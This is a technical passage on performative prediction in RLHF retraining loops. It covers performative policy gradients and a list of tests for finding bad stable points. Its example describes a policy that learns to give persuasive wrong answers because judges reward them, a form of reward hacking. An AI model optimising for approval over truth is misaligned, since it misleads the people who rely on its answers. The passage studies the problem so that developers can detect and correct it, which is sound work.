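Navigation apps, which Kehrenberg and colleagues use as an example of performative prediction, show the difference. Suppose an app sends a share $\theta$ of drivers down a shortcut. The shortcut saves each of them $10(1-\theta)$ minutes, because it fills up with traffic, and the main road always saves 4. At $\theta=0.6$ both routes save 4 minutes, so no driver would gain by switching and the policy is stable. At $\theta=0.3$ the shortcut saves 7 minutes, and drivers on both routes save an average of 4.9.

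The app finds the better policy if it accounts for how traffic responds. The average saving is $\theta\cdot10(1-\theta)+4(1-\theta)$, and its slope has two parts:

$$\underbrace{10(1-\theta)-4}_{\text{roads held fixed}}\;\underbrace{-\,10\,\theta}_{\text{roads respond}}$$

The first part alone is zero at 0.6, where ordinary retraining stops. The sum is zero at 0.3.

*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) derives this kind of correction for tasks with many steps. The gradient includes the usual term, which raises the probability of actions that do better than average. Two more terms account for how the policy changes the rewards and how it changes what happens after each action. The algorithm runs the current policy, estimates all three terms from the results, updates the policy slightly, and repeats.

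They tested it in a gridworld, a simulated board on which an agent moves from square to square, against two methods that seek stability. After 1,000 rounds, their method's return, averaged over 20 runs, was about 18, while that of the more stable of the other two stayed near 0. The more stable method's behaviour changed by less than $10^{-14}$ from round to round, whereas theirs was still changing by about $10^{-2}$. A developer who chose the method that changed least would have ended up with the worst policy.

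The theoretical guarantee is weaker than this result. For the class of environments that Basu and colleagues analyse in most detail, returns lie between $-R/(1-\gamma)$ and $R/(1-\gamma)$, where $R$ is the largest reward and $\gamma$ is the weight on future rewards. The theorem allows a remaining shortfall of about $R/(1-\gamma)$, half of that range. The number of samples needed also grows with the square of a coverage ratio, so good actions that the policy rarely tries are still a problem for the method.

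Applying the method to RLHF would require knowing how the refitted reward model changes with the policy, which foresighted policy optimisation tries to estimate. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids such derivatives by estimating the gradient from the returns of slightly altered policies, but in RLHF each altered policy would need its own round of labelling and refitting. The benefit would also be limited if the judges' tastes are fixed, because the policy would then affect only the reward model's scores and not the true reward of a given response.

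### When exploration makes the policy worse

Exploration removes errors in the reward model, including errors that happened to be useful. In the earlier example about a long document, the judges prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a careful one. Suppose the reward model at first scores the persuasive answer at 0, far below the judges' approval of 2.5. With $\beta=0.1$, the policy then gives careful answers almost every time, and its average true reward is 2.0. If exploration showed the judges the persuasive answer, the refitted reward model would score it at 2.5, and the average true reward would fall to 0.13.

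Developers who widen the search should therefore first improve the judging by giving judges more time, better evidence or AI assistance. More varied data also make a reward model of limited capacity trade accuracy on some kinds of response for accuracy on others. A larger model reduces that problem but needs more computation and more labels.

### Tests that could expose a bad stable point

Developers need to know which cause they face before choosing a remedy. Each test below provides evidence that the retraining loop does not collect.

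| Test | Cause it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the policy's outputs with a fixed set of good outputs from other sources | Good responses that the reward model undervalues | Kinds of good response that the set also lacks |
| Compare the policy with independently trained ones | Missing responses or a reward model that is too simple | Weaknesses that the policies share, such as those due to the same judges |
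| Measure the diversity of outputs | Narrowing | Whether the lost responses were good |
| Edit outputs slightly and check whether the reward model predicts the judges' picks | A reward model with the wrong slope | Better responses that are very different |
| Have experts re-judge a sample slowly | Judges who approve of the wrong outputs | Responses that the policy never gives |

The first test can require few comparisons if the outside set contains B. The reward model predicts that B will beat A1 12% of the time, but judges pick B 88% of the time, so ten comparisons would usually reveal the error. The policy with $\beta=0.2$ would take an average of three rounds of 5,000 pairs to produce B once. If judges prefer an outside response and the reward model already scores it highly, the cause is either a reference policy that rarely gives such responses or incomplete optimisation. Developers should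 keep the set out of the training data, since a reward model trained on it could pass the test and still undervalue other good responses.

Comparing independently trained policies gives an estimate of how much better one is than another. In 89% of comparisons, judges would prefer a policy that had found B to one that gives only A1 and A2, which corresponds to a gap of about two points. A tie is less informative, because both policies may have missed the same response. The policies should therefore differ in their starting models and training data, not only in their random seeds.

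Diversity is easy to measure but is a poor guide to quality. One measure is the effective number of responses, which is the exponential of the entropy and equals the number of equally common responses that would have the same entropy. It is 1.8 for the policy that gives only A1 and A2, and 1.0 for the much better policy that always gives B. A fall in diversity mainly indicates that the next round's comparisons will be less informative.

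The edit test would reveal the error in the linear reward model that drove its policy past the peak of the true reward. At the stable point, the model predicts the reward of the policy's output perfectly. If developers moved that output one unit back towards the origin, its true reward would rise by about 2.5 points, but its predicted reward would fall by 0.6. Judges who follow the true reward would prefer the edited output 92% of the time, while the model predicts 34%. With text, an edit might make an answer shorter or less confident and leave the rest unchanged.

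Expert re-judging works best if the experts rate each answer as well as compare pairs. In the document example with $\beta=0.1$, only about 24 of 200 random pairs would pair a careful answer with a persuasive wrong one. Ordinary judges would pick the wrong answer in about 15 of those, and experts who follow the true reward would do so in about 3. Most of the other pairs contain two persuasive wrong answers, and comparing those would show no disagreement between experts and ordinary judges. If the experts also marked each answer as right or wrong, they would find that 94% were wrong.

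### Why another round of retraining is not a test

At a stable point, a further round of labels leaves the reward model unchanged, whether the policy is good or bad. Developers may find this reassuring, but it isn't evidence that the policy is good. A useful test must be likely to give different results for good and bad policies.

If developers run a further round to check whether an undervalued response like B exists, the round will certainly find nothing if B does not exist, but with $\beta=0.2$ it will also miss B 72% of the time if B does exist. A round that finds nothing multiplies the odds that B exists by only 0.72. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor is 0.99998, so even a hundred such rounds would give almost no information. When the judges are wrong, more labels from them provide no evidence against the error.

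If a round changes the reward model, the loop had not settled, but the change may not be an improvement. When preferences are circular, the policy can keep changing without getting better. In the example of the persuasive answer, learning the judges' preferences more accurately makes the policy worse.
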